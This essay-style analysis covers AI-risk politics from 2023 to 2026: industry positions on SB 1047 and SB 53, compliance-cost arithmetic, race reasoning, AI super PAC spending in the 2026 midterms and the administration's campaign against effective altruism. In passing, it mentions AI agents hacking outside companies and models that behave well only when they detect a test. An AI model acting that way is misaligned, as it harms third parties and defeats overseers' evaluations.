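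Some European critics think the warnings helped AI companies avoid regulation. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI executives with the tobacco executives who met in New York in 1953 and decided to call for more research. He argues that AI executives escape regulation by talking about future dangers, which makes present dangers look small and makes it seem that only the companies building AI can control it. He notes that Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction statement in September 2023 and praised the companies' voluntary rules moments later. He doesn't claim to know of any agreement among the companies, and thinks their leaders more likely saw that the warnings worked.

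Sacks and Kayser-Bril can both be right only if the warnings led to heavy rules in one place and light ones in another. Kayser-Bril also criticizes the executives who signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause for not pausing their own work. That is a fair criticism of Musk, who founded a new laboratory that month, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the letter.

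### What the companies did about the laws

The strongest evidence for capture is Altman's proposal to the Senate in May 2023 that a new agency license the most capable models. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025) quotes his call for "some sort of global licensing and regulatory framework" at the frontier. A licensing requirement protects established companies better than almost any other rule, because a newcomer can't sell anything until it has a licence. A start-up with a year's cash would spend half of it waiting six months for approval. Altman said that small companies should be exempt, but OpenAI already had the leading model and would have been well placed to influence the standards.

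OpenAI behaved differently when it faced actual legislation. In 2022 it lobbied the European Union not to treat general-purpose systems like its own as high-risk by default. Days after his Senate testimony, Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, then withdrew the threat. In May 2025 he told the Senate that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous".

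A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, provided a clearer test. It was meant to prevent mass casualties and very costly damage, and would have made developers of the largest models write safety plans, submit to audits and be able to shut their models down. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) objected that this idea of safety differed from the White House's earlier one, which included discrimination, and that the language of catastrophic risk mostly served particular commercial and political interests. But OpenAI, Google and Meta, whose interests it supposedly served, opposed the bill, while Musk supported it. Anthropic asked legislators to weaken it, partly by limiting the state's power to act before any harm occurred. After they made many of the changes, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Newsom vetoed it, partly because it covered only the largest models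 when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, replaced most of those duties with disclosure. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The California State Assembly's analysis called the law "much narrower" than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". Anthropic was the only major AI company to back the bill openly. The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI put legal pressure on the law's supporters.

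| Law or proposal | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Signed the 2025 code of practice | Lobbied to narrow the high-risk class; signed the code | Signed the code, with misgivings | Refused to sign the code | Duties for all general-purpose models, stricter ones above 10^25 operations |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Sought changes, then cautiously favourable | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed | Safety plans, audits and shutdown ability for models costing over $100 million; vetoed |
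| California SB 53 (2025) | Endorsed | Asked California to accept federal or European compliance instead | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Public safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Called an early version too broad; welcomed the signed law | Welcomed the signed law | Trade groups it belongs to opposed the bill | Trade groups it belongs to opposed the bill | Close to SB 53, with 72 hours to report an incident |
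| Ten-year federal ban on state AI laws (2025) | Opposed | Had asked the White House for relief from state laws | Lobbied for it | Lobbied for it | Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |

The code of practice in the first row is a voluntary guide to complying with the European law. Anthropic's position on preemption, the replacement of state laws by a federal rule, is less distinctive than the table suggests. Amodei (2025) says in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that the company has always preferred one national standard, and that it objected to banning state laws with nothing in their place.

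Google, Meta and OpenAI mostly resisted these rules or tried to soften them, though they should have supported them if they wanted a barrier to competition. The capture theory therefore doesn't explain the industry's behavior, at least for these laws. It might still be true of Anthropic, which supported more of them than its rivals did. One way to test that is to check who would have paid under the laws.

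### One compliance bill, two developers

Suppose that obeying a safety law costs every developer $2 million a year. The figure is invented, and real costs would rise somewhat with size. A start-up with $10 million in revenue would spend

$2 million ÷ $10 million = 20%

of it on compliance. Anthropic, at its pace of August 2026, would spend

$2 million ÷ $65 billion ≈ 0.003%.

Relative to revenue, the start-up's burden is 6,500 times heavier. Under a rule like this, Andreessen and Sacks would have a very good argument.

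SB 53's full duties apply only to a developer that has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

| Developer | Annual revenue | Same rule for everyone | SB 53's full duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | $10 million | 20% | Exempt |
| Company just over the revenue threshold | $500 million | 0.4% | 0.4%, if it has also passed 10^26 operations |
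| Anthropic, August 2026 pace | $65 billion | 0.003% | 0.003% |

The full duties now cost a company at most 0.4% of its revenue. That is still 130 times Anthropic's share, so a mid-sized rival is at some disadvantage, but this is very unlikely to drive it out of business.

The computing threshold protects small companies even more, because few of them can afford to reach it. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second when training a model. Reaching 10^26 takes

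10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 70 million chip-hours,

or about $140 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The compliance bill would add 1.4% to that. The price of computing does far more than SB 53 to keep newcomers out of the frontier.

Amodei says Anthropic proposed an early version of the revenue exemption to protect start-ups. He exaggerates slightly when he says the law exempts every company below $500 million in revenue, because a smaller company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must still publish basic information about it and report serious incidents. Even so, a company that wanted to keep start-ups out of the market would not normally ask legislators to exempt them.

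Sacks was not persuaded, and he repeated the charge in August 2026, after leaving his White House post. Amodei, in his reply to Baker, wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. Sacks then objected that a regulatory agency would be a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. He feared that models would wait for approval while China went ahead. This is a reasonable objection to licensing, but SB 53 does not make models wait for approval. Kahn sides with Amodei on the general point, noting that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants despite strict rules that chains can meet more easily than family businesses.

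The thresholds do not fully refute the claim of regulatory capture. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will pass 10^26 operations, and legislators can lower a revenue limit later. A company can also gain from rules that are too weak. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks before SB 53 required them, so the law required little change from them and let them say that the state regulated them. This version of the charge fits the evidence better than Sacks's does. However, when Anthropic endorsed the bill, it also asked that regulators be able to update the rules as the technology advances, which suggests that it did not want them to stay weak.

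### Fear as a reason to race

Altman wrote in 2015 that since AI was coming anyway, someone other than Google should build it first. Anthropic's founders later applied much the same reasoning to OpenAI. The argument assumes that somebody will build the technology regardless, that the outcome depends on who does, that the new company is more careful than its rivals, and that its joining the race will not make the race much more dangerous.

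The last assumption is easy to overlook. Let r be the risk of catastrophe if a careless company wins, c the risk if the careful one does, and w the chance that the careful company wins once it enters. Let d be the extra risk from a faster race, which applies whoever wins. Entering lowers the overall risk only if

w × (r − c) > d.

If r is 20%, c is 10% and w is 30%, the left side comes to 3 percentage points. A founder who makes rivals hurry enough to add 4 points of risk has raised the overall risk, even if he is twice as careful as they are. These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones, which helps the founders because no outsider can prove them wrong.

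The argument that a careful company should build AI before less careful ones do serves that company's interests. It makes growth look like a safety measure and attracts skilled people who might otherwise refuse to work on something they fear. It also doesn't specify when to stop. OpenAI's founders thought they were more careful than Google, Anthropic's founders thought they were more careful than OpenAI, and Musk started xAI while warning about both Google and OpenAI.

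According to one former employee, this reasoning guides Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, publicly resigned in September 2026. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprints his statement that both companies are "gambling with our lives". Coxon said that OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

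Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, largely agreed, speaking for himself. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Evan Hubinger added that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one. This weakens the case for racing, because if the careful company does not know how to make superintelligence safe either, c may be close to r and its winning would bring little benefit.

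The companies' conduct is mixed. Anthropic had a first version of Claude in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT, and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. By waiting, it probably gave up the lead in a market now worth tens of billions of dollars a year. This decision is the best evidence that its founders once meant to avoid speeding up the race. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT had already sped up the race, and has competed for the best model ever since. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack in July 2026 and kept some of its largest runs on hold for longer. By 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

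Companies' records on legislation also help test whether they race only because their rivals do. A company in that position should want rules that slow everyone down, including itself. Anthropic partly passes this test because it backed disclosure laws, but it has asked for little that would limit how fast it builds. OpenAI does worse because, after taking the respectable position in 2024 that such rules should come from the federal government rather than California, Altman told the Senate the next year that he did not want federal pre-release approval either. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development.

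### Sincere belief and convenient belief

An AI executive can profit from warning about extinction and still believe the warning, just as a doctor who sells a vaccine may believe the disease is deadly. To show that the executive is pretending, critics need evidence that would be less likely if the executive were sincere.

Statements made before the speakers had anything to gain help in judging whether self-interest explains the warnings. Shane Legg told LessWrong readers in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century, when DeepMind was a tiny start-up with nothing to sell. Altman published his blog post on superhuman machines ten months before OpenAI's launch. Private statements are stronger evidence, and in the emails from Musk's lawsuit, Altman and Musk discussed the danger much as they did in public.

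Warnings that people make at their own expense are also hard to explain as marketing. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI eventually let him keep them. According to AInauten's *We have started losing control of AI*, Coxon wrote that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Marks says that concern rises with seniority at AI companies. One would expect the opposite if the leadership had invented the danger and only junior staff believed it. However, he is describing his own colleagues, and nobody has surveyed them independently.

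Some apparent sacrifices are weaker evidence that a company is acting against its own interests. Amodei says that Anthropic gives up significant revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control. The lost revenue is a real cost, but the refusal also helps Anthropic in Washington, where it wants tighter controls on the chips its Chinese rivals need.

All this makes it unlikely that the founders' warnings are outright pretence. It gives much less support to their belief that they should be the ones to build the technology. Academics with no shares in any AI company also think AI might cause extinction, but hardly anyone outside a given company thinks the world is safer because that particular company is in the lead. People readily and sincerely believe things that make them rich and important, so even proof that the founders are sincere would not settle whether they reasoned well.

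Commitments made in advance would provide better evidence. A company could state which test result or failure in its safety research would make it stop, and let outsiders check. If the condition was met and the company stopped despite heavy losses, that would be strong evidence that it acts on its fear. Rewriting the condition as it drew near would be evidence of the opposite. Internal documents would help outsiders assess the marketing and capture claims. The Musk trial made public what OpenAI's founders wrote to one another in 2015, but outsiders have nothing comparable on Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos or its reasons for supporting SB 53.

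## Election money, new bills and the White House campaign against effective altruism, 2025–2026

In August 2025, while California's legislature was still debating SB 53, opponents of such laws launched Leading the Future, the first large super PAC devoted to AI. A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Both sides in the argument over AI had until then mostly tried to persuade officials, but now they were trying to influence who was elected.

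### The rival groups

Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), published in the left-leaning Intercept, describes the method as collecting a huge sum, using it against candidates who want to regulate the industry, and giving to friendly candidates in both parties. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave the group $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million together, according to filings cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

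Public First started a few months later to push for stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, and Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to a super PAC (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). Both networks have one committee for Democrats and another for Republicans. Public First also announced a $15 million project aimed at conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

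*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) distinguishes both networks from the "AI populists", who care more about who controls AI than about what it might do by itself. Guardrails Alliance gets its money from AI company employees and from teachers' and professors' unions. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, helps lead Tomorrow Together. These committees mostly attack candidates, and they want to make taking the industry's money embarrassing.

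QuitGPT's boycott campaign, *Bleeding the Future*, asks politicians to refuse donations from the super PAC Leading the Future and says that more than 50 grassroots organisations have joined it. It says "ChatGPT and Palantir" are running the super PAC. But the donors it names are individuals, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale, and a company's staff may not share its president's politics. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that OpenAI employees had given hundreds of thousands of dollars to Alex Bores, the candidate Brockman's super PAC most wanted to defeat, and to groups backing him.

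### Money raised and money spent

Headlines about AI money in the midterms often reported how much donors had contributed, which was much more than had been spent on candidates. *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, a post on an effective altruism forum, put contributions by AI companies and their investors at roughly $185 million in spring 2026. In April, Transformer (2026) showed only $11.71 million spent on races, more than two-thirds of it by the industry's side.

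By 6 November the total had reached $72.3 million, and committees that want stronger rules had overtaken those that want lighter ones. The safety and populist groups had spent $44.4 million, about 60% more than the $27.9 million spent by the industry's allies.

These totals come from a source with ties to one side. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism owns Transformer, according to civictech.guide's *Transformer*, and most of Transformer's funding comes from Coefficient Giving. But the tracker takes its figures automatically from the Federal Election Commission, as Transformer's *About This Tracker* explains, so anyone can check them. A separate tracker run by Molly White, a critic of the cryptocurrency industry, shows a similar total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

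Leading the Future began with about $100 million and finished with just over $20 million, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). This suggests it spent roughly $80 million, but the tracker records at most $27.9 million of spending for or against candidates. Salaries, consultants and general advertising about AI could account for part of the difference, and the opening figure may have included money that was promised but not received.

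Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of The Intercept's findings, reports that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks disclosure rules. Adding the $30 million to the $27.9 million may count some of the money twice.

Sledge reports that Anthropic forbade Public First's nonprofit to spend the company's $40 million gift on elections. If the nonprofit complied, none of that money bought campaign advertisements. The gift could still have helped the super PACs indirectly, because a nonprofit that no longer has to raise money for its own staff can ask other donors to pay for campaigns.

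### The races

The two main networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, more than two-fifths of it on one candidate, Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act. He ran in a Manhattan district where the Democratic nominee was almost certain to win the seat.

| Race | Spending by AI committees | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
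| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's network: $3.2 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), depending on the count | Graham lost |
| Montana 1 | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint lost |
| North Carolina 1 | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary; Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her later | Buckhout lost |
| Florida 25 | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D); Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
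| Colorado 8 | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2 | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Marques lost the general election |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

After the primaries, Leading the Future became cautious and spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) calls this a "back the winners" strategy, in which a committee gives fairly small sums to candidates who will win anyway. This earns the candidates' goodwill and improves the committee's record. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

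### What a Democratic wave does to the evidence

Democrats won control of Congress and took more than 40 House seats from Republicans. In such a year, a committee's record mostly depends on which party it supported. According to PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026), the two main Republican congressional funds spent 3% and 4% of their general-election money on winners, while their Democratic counterparts spent 100% and 91%.

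Public First's results follow the same pattern. Gage lists nine of its general-election candidates. All four Democrats won and four of the five Republicans lost, so party alone would have predicted eight of the nine results. The populists' boast of defeating 11 out of 11 targets is weaker than it sounds, because it counts Jon Husted of Ohio, who was on both committees' lists, twice, and nine of the ten people targeted were Republicans. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles. The national swing to Democrats cannot explain his defeat, although many local factors might.

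The wave also hurt Leading the Future. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) found that pro-AI groups had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats. Leading the Future's three losses in competitive races are therefore poor evidence that its support harmed the candidates it backed, although Graham's opponent did win while calling her "Data Center Darline".

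Primaries are a better test because both candidates belong to the same party. In New York, Bores lost even though Public First, which supported him, spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future, which opposed him. But Micah Lasher, who beat him, had also campaigned on AI safety. The industry's donors defeated a legislator they disliked, but Lasher will probably vote for regulation too. Bores told The Intercept that the money had drawn more attention to AI as a political issue. He had an incentive to say so after losing, but Leading the Future did retreat to safe seats afterwards.

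The AI committees provided less than 2% of the outside spending in the primaries and the general election, which PaidForPolitics puts at about $4 billion.

Both networks say they will return in 2028. Anthropic is preparing separately, and in October it advertised for someone to teach presidential candidates of both parties about AI policy and to run its political funding. *Anthropic launching 'presidential engagement' effort ahead of 2028 election* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Bruce Freed of the nonpartisan Center for Political Accountability, who had not seen a company formalise this kind of work before and interpreted it as an attempt at "shaping or staving off government regulation". Because one person will do both jobs, candidates will find it harder to treat the company's advice as disinterested.

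### Data centres

On the same day, voters in about ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI. In all but one, voters chose to ban, halt or limit the centres, according to *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026), an essay by a critic of the technology industry. Almost 20 of the measures were in Ohio.

Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for federal office or governor in which Democratic campaigns or their allies ran advertisements against big technology companies, at an estimated cost of $60 million. It had found only two such advertisements between 2020 and 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against these companies and wants Democrats to keep attacking them, so it has reason to stress the message's success. The advertisements are public, though. Their most common subjects were the cost of living and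 corruption in Washington, and a few warned of AI's dangers.

Voters' anger therefore had little to do with fear of extinction. The networks' own candidates hardly tested the extinction argument in public either, because most of the AI committees' spring advertising was about healthcare, prices and corruption and did not mention AI. A town that objects to a data centre's noise or its effect on electricity bills is satisfied if the company builds somewhere else. People who want to slow AI may welcome any vote against a data centre, but moving the project does nothing about superintelligence.

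The anger may have helped to cause the wave, which also complicates the comparison with it. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) concludes that the anger helped Democrats win. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, though the question combined two subjects and relied on voters to explain their own choices. Some Republicans accept this explanation of the result. In *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*, Trump's former press secretary Spicer (2026) urges the party to turn the president's voluntary agreement with AI companies into law before 2028.

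### The Pentagon and "Americanism"

The Trump administration's dispute with Anthropic began over military contracts. Anthropic refused to let the armed forces use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon wanted no such limits. In March 2026 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might endanger national security. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* reported the decision in the same week as the first primaries involving AI money.

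Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth blamed effective altruism for the dispute, saying Anthropic had used the movement's "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm the United States military into submission". This is an odd description of the dispute, because people can object to surveillance and to weapons that choose their own targets without having any view about superintelligence. Civil liberties groups did so long before Anthropic existed.

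In September the attacks widened, after AI agents had hacked outside companies and the heads of several laboratories had called for slower development. The Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" in mid-September. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research, called the movement's ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian". According to *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026), the administration targeted effective altruists because it feared that regulation would help China and hurt the stock market. About 70% of effective altruists in a 2024 survey leaned left, so attacking them might discredit the whole case for regulation.

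A memo then circulated in the White House. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that a political adviser to Trump who works outside the White House wrote it. The memo says effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and prefers "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". It names Dario Amodei among the people who built the movement and calls his family's connections "the Anthropic knot".

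Amodei does have a tie to effective altruism, since his brother-in-law, Holden Karnofsky, used to run Open Philanthropy. But Amodei did not found the movement, which grew out of a giving pledge that the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started in 2009. The memo also lists abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds" without directly connecting them to Amodei. The September warnings contradict its larger inference that concern about AI is a product of this one movement. Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk also called for slowing down, and a board with two members close to effective altruism had fired Altman.

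Anthropic has responded by denying that it belongs to the effective altruism movement. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology," and her brother has also said that he does not belong. Given the company's first investors and trustees, these denials are not very convincing as an account of its past, but they may well describe how the Amodeis see themselves now.

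Effective altruists could give a better reply by accepting part of the charge. They do believe that a stranger abroad matters as much as a neighbour, and some of them worry about the welfare of shrimp. But the movement's best-known charities protect children from malaria, which is hard to describe as neglecting families. The movement also has critics outside the administration, including a Democratic donor with money in an AI company, who told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous".

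The government continued to deal with the company despite the campaign. On 29 September Amodei went to the White House with other chief executives and signed the self-regulation agreement that Spicer now wants made into law.

### Who pays the critics?

During the same weeks, conservative outlets examined who funds the people who warn about AI. On 17 September the Washington Examiner reported that organisations that issue these warnings were backed by Anthropic's allies (Crozier, 2026, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*). The article's subjects include the Tarbell Center, which trains and pays journalists who cover AI.

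The funding ties that the Examiner describes are real, and readers of a journalist paid in this way should know about them. By putting "independent" in quotation marks in its headline, the Examiner also implies that the groups do not form their own opinions or that they serve Anthropic. Moskovitz was paying for work on AI risk more than five years before Anthropic existed, which is evidence against the second suggestion. To show that funding influences the coverage, the Examiner would need examples of stories that a Tarbell journalist softened, dropped or slanted to suit a funder. At least one example points the other way, as Tarbell's own Transformer has criticised the AI safety community's insularity.

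Four days later the Foundation for Freedom Online, a conservative group that campaigns against online censorship, went further in *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026). The article documents that some AI safety experts used to work on disinformation, that METR collaborates with RAND, and that RAND gets more than half its money from the federal government. It then infers that a "partisan class" is growing and wants to oversee technology as it once oversaw social media. METR's tests of what AI systems can do are a different activity from removing posts, even though people who change jobs take their habits with them. The support of METR's chief executive for open borders, which the article also mentions, has no bearing on whether the tests are accurate.

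OpenAI had asked a similar question a year before. In 2025, while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, it subpoenaed documents from at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. Several belonged to or worked with the existential-risk networks, including the Future of Life Institute and Encode, a small group that had campaigned for SB 53. OpenAI suspected that Musk was financing or directing its critics. It had some grounds for asking, since Encode had filed a brief in the case opposing OpenAI's restructuring and Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015.

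Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said that a sheriff's deputy came to his home at dinner time to deliver the demand, which covered his private messages about SB 53. He denied that Musk funded the group. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, replied that such requests were normal in a lawsuit and that the public deserved to know who was paying. Calvin inferred that OpenAI wanted to intimidate its opponents while the legislature was considering the bill. The request for messages about SB 53 supports his inference, because they would reveal little about Musk's money, but it does not prove OpenAI's intent, since lawyers often ask for more than they need. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

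The Examiner and OpenAI both started from a real financial or legal connection and suspected that a rich man or company was speaking through someone else. The subpoenas were more serious because a small charity can ignore a hostile article but has to hire a lawyer to answer a subpoena.

### A ban and a compact

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, both on the left, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine *Reason* objects that the bill would also ban existing systems (*Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*, November 2026). Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority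 for the new Congress. Democrats will control that Congress, but Trump could veto a ban.

The ideas in the bill plainly come from the networks. Bostrom and Yudkowsky made superintelligence a subject of public argument, Yudkowsky and Soares had spent a year calling for a worldwide ban on it, and in October 2025 the Future of Life Institute had published a statement asking governments to prohibit it until scientists agreed it was safe and the public wanted it. Sanders's motives were more mixed, since he had already demanded a halt to new data centres in December 2025, mainly because of jobs, energy and the power of billionaires. Without the networks he would very likely still have written a bill against the AI companies, but it would probably have dealt with those subjects rather than superintelligence.

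Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, made a milder proposal on 30 November in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026). He warned that AI might soon begin improving itself without human direction, and he wants other countries to sign a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and accidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. A parliamentary committee had asked in September for a British law on AI, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026).

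The tipping point Burnham describes is the self-improving machine that I. J. Good wrote about, an idea the networks kept discussing when few politicians had heard of it. Britain can also make the offer with some authority because Rishi Sunak, partly under the networks' influence, hosted a summit and set up a testing institute. By November 2026, however, a prime minister could have heard the same warning from the heads of the largest AI companies, and "humans must remain in control" appeals to people who have never thought about extinction. The compact is also much closer to what those companies accept than to what Yudkowsky wants, since a government could agree to every part of it and still let them build superintelligence.

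## The dispute inside the movement over working with AI companies, 2025–2026

The networks are divided over whether people who believe advanced AI might escape human control should help to build it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith and Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had both warned of this risk for years. In November 2025 Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, where he had worked full-time since 2019, to help design Claude's character at Anthropic. His post explaining the move also discussed people who worry about AI safety and work for the companies building AI. A year later Soares signed a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

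### The argument for taking part

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds of disaster. He thinks the odds depend on how developers train, test and guard their systems, and that one careful company can improve them across the industry. The full argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone will build superintelligence whatever safety advocates do.
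2. A careful company with some of the best models can do safety research that outsiders cannot.
3. Its example makes rivals more careful, and its knowledge helps legislators.
4. Safety advocates who stay out give up this influence.

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build it first. The AI professor David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that people in the companies are wrong to think a halt is impossible. He argued, in testimony published on openparliament.ca, that the race depends on huge numbers of chips and the energy to run them, and could not continue at this pace without them. A halt is therefore physically possible, but the United States and China might not agree to one.

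The belief that others will build AI anyway is also partly self-fulfilling. In a LessWrong discussion, Jaan Tallinn denied that AI would have come much later without his investments. He accepted, though, that criticism of them was fair under one theory of rational choice, in which people should decide as if they were choosing for everyone who reasons as they do. Any one investor or founder may be replaceable, but the founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all joined the race because they distrusted whoever was ahead, and without them the race would have three fewer competitors.

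The most damaging objection to the argument is still that another strong competitor speeds up the race, which could bring superintelligence sooner even if it is inevitable. Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field" and says Anthropic has tried to manage this tension but made many mistakes. He doesn't estimate how much the company has sped up AI or how much danger it has prevented.

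A stronger argument for working with AI companies is that some safety problems, such as a model that behaves well only when it detects a test, appear only in capable systems, and a company that trains such systems can study them early. But safety research can also improve the company's product. Before they founded Anthropic, Amodei and a colleague helped develop a way to train AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. They intended the method to make AI follow human wishes, and it later helped make ChatGPT useful enough for a mass market.

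One of Amodei's own proposals also weakens the case for building models in order to study them. He wants a law that would require companies to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Researchers could then study the best models without training their own. For now, outsiders need a company's permission for that access, so employees still have an advantage in studying its models.

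Amodei relies most on the argument from example, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. The Future of Life Institute's safety ratings of nine companies provide a rough check on this claim. In summer 2026 Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. OpenAI led on assessing risks, and Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, but xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

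In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers also noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all reversed earlier bans on military use. "Boy oh boy has that changed," the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Some companies have improved, but having a careful leader in the industry has not raised standards at the weakest companies. Anthropic has itself followed the industry on military work, though with limits that the Pentagon resented.

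Legislators need advice from people who know how companies train models, but that advice also reflects the adviser's interests. Anthropic, for example, asked California to weaken its 2024 safety bill before cautiously supporting it. Amodei's latest proposals would restrict the company more, including a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve later ones.

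Employees can also press for change from inside. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that leading researchers were doing so at OpenAI and Anthropic. They have influence because the companies need them, but this may not last, since a company whose AI does most of the research has less to fear from a resignation. Anthropic has said that Claude wrote over 90% of its code in September 2026, according to *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

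Resigning from an AI company can also bring influence. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Fortune (2026) and other national outlets covered his warning. His colleague Evan Hubinger answered that staff "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Newport treated that admission as a threat in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Even if Anthropic's participation lowers the total risk, most of the people exposed to that risk never agreed to it.

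### The LessWrong essay

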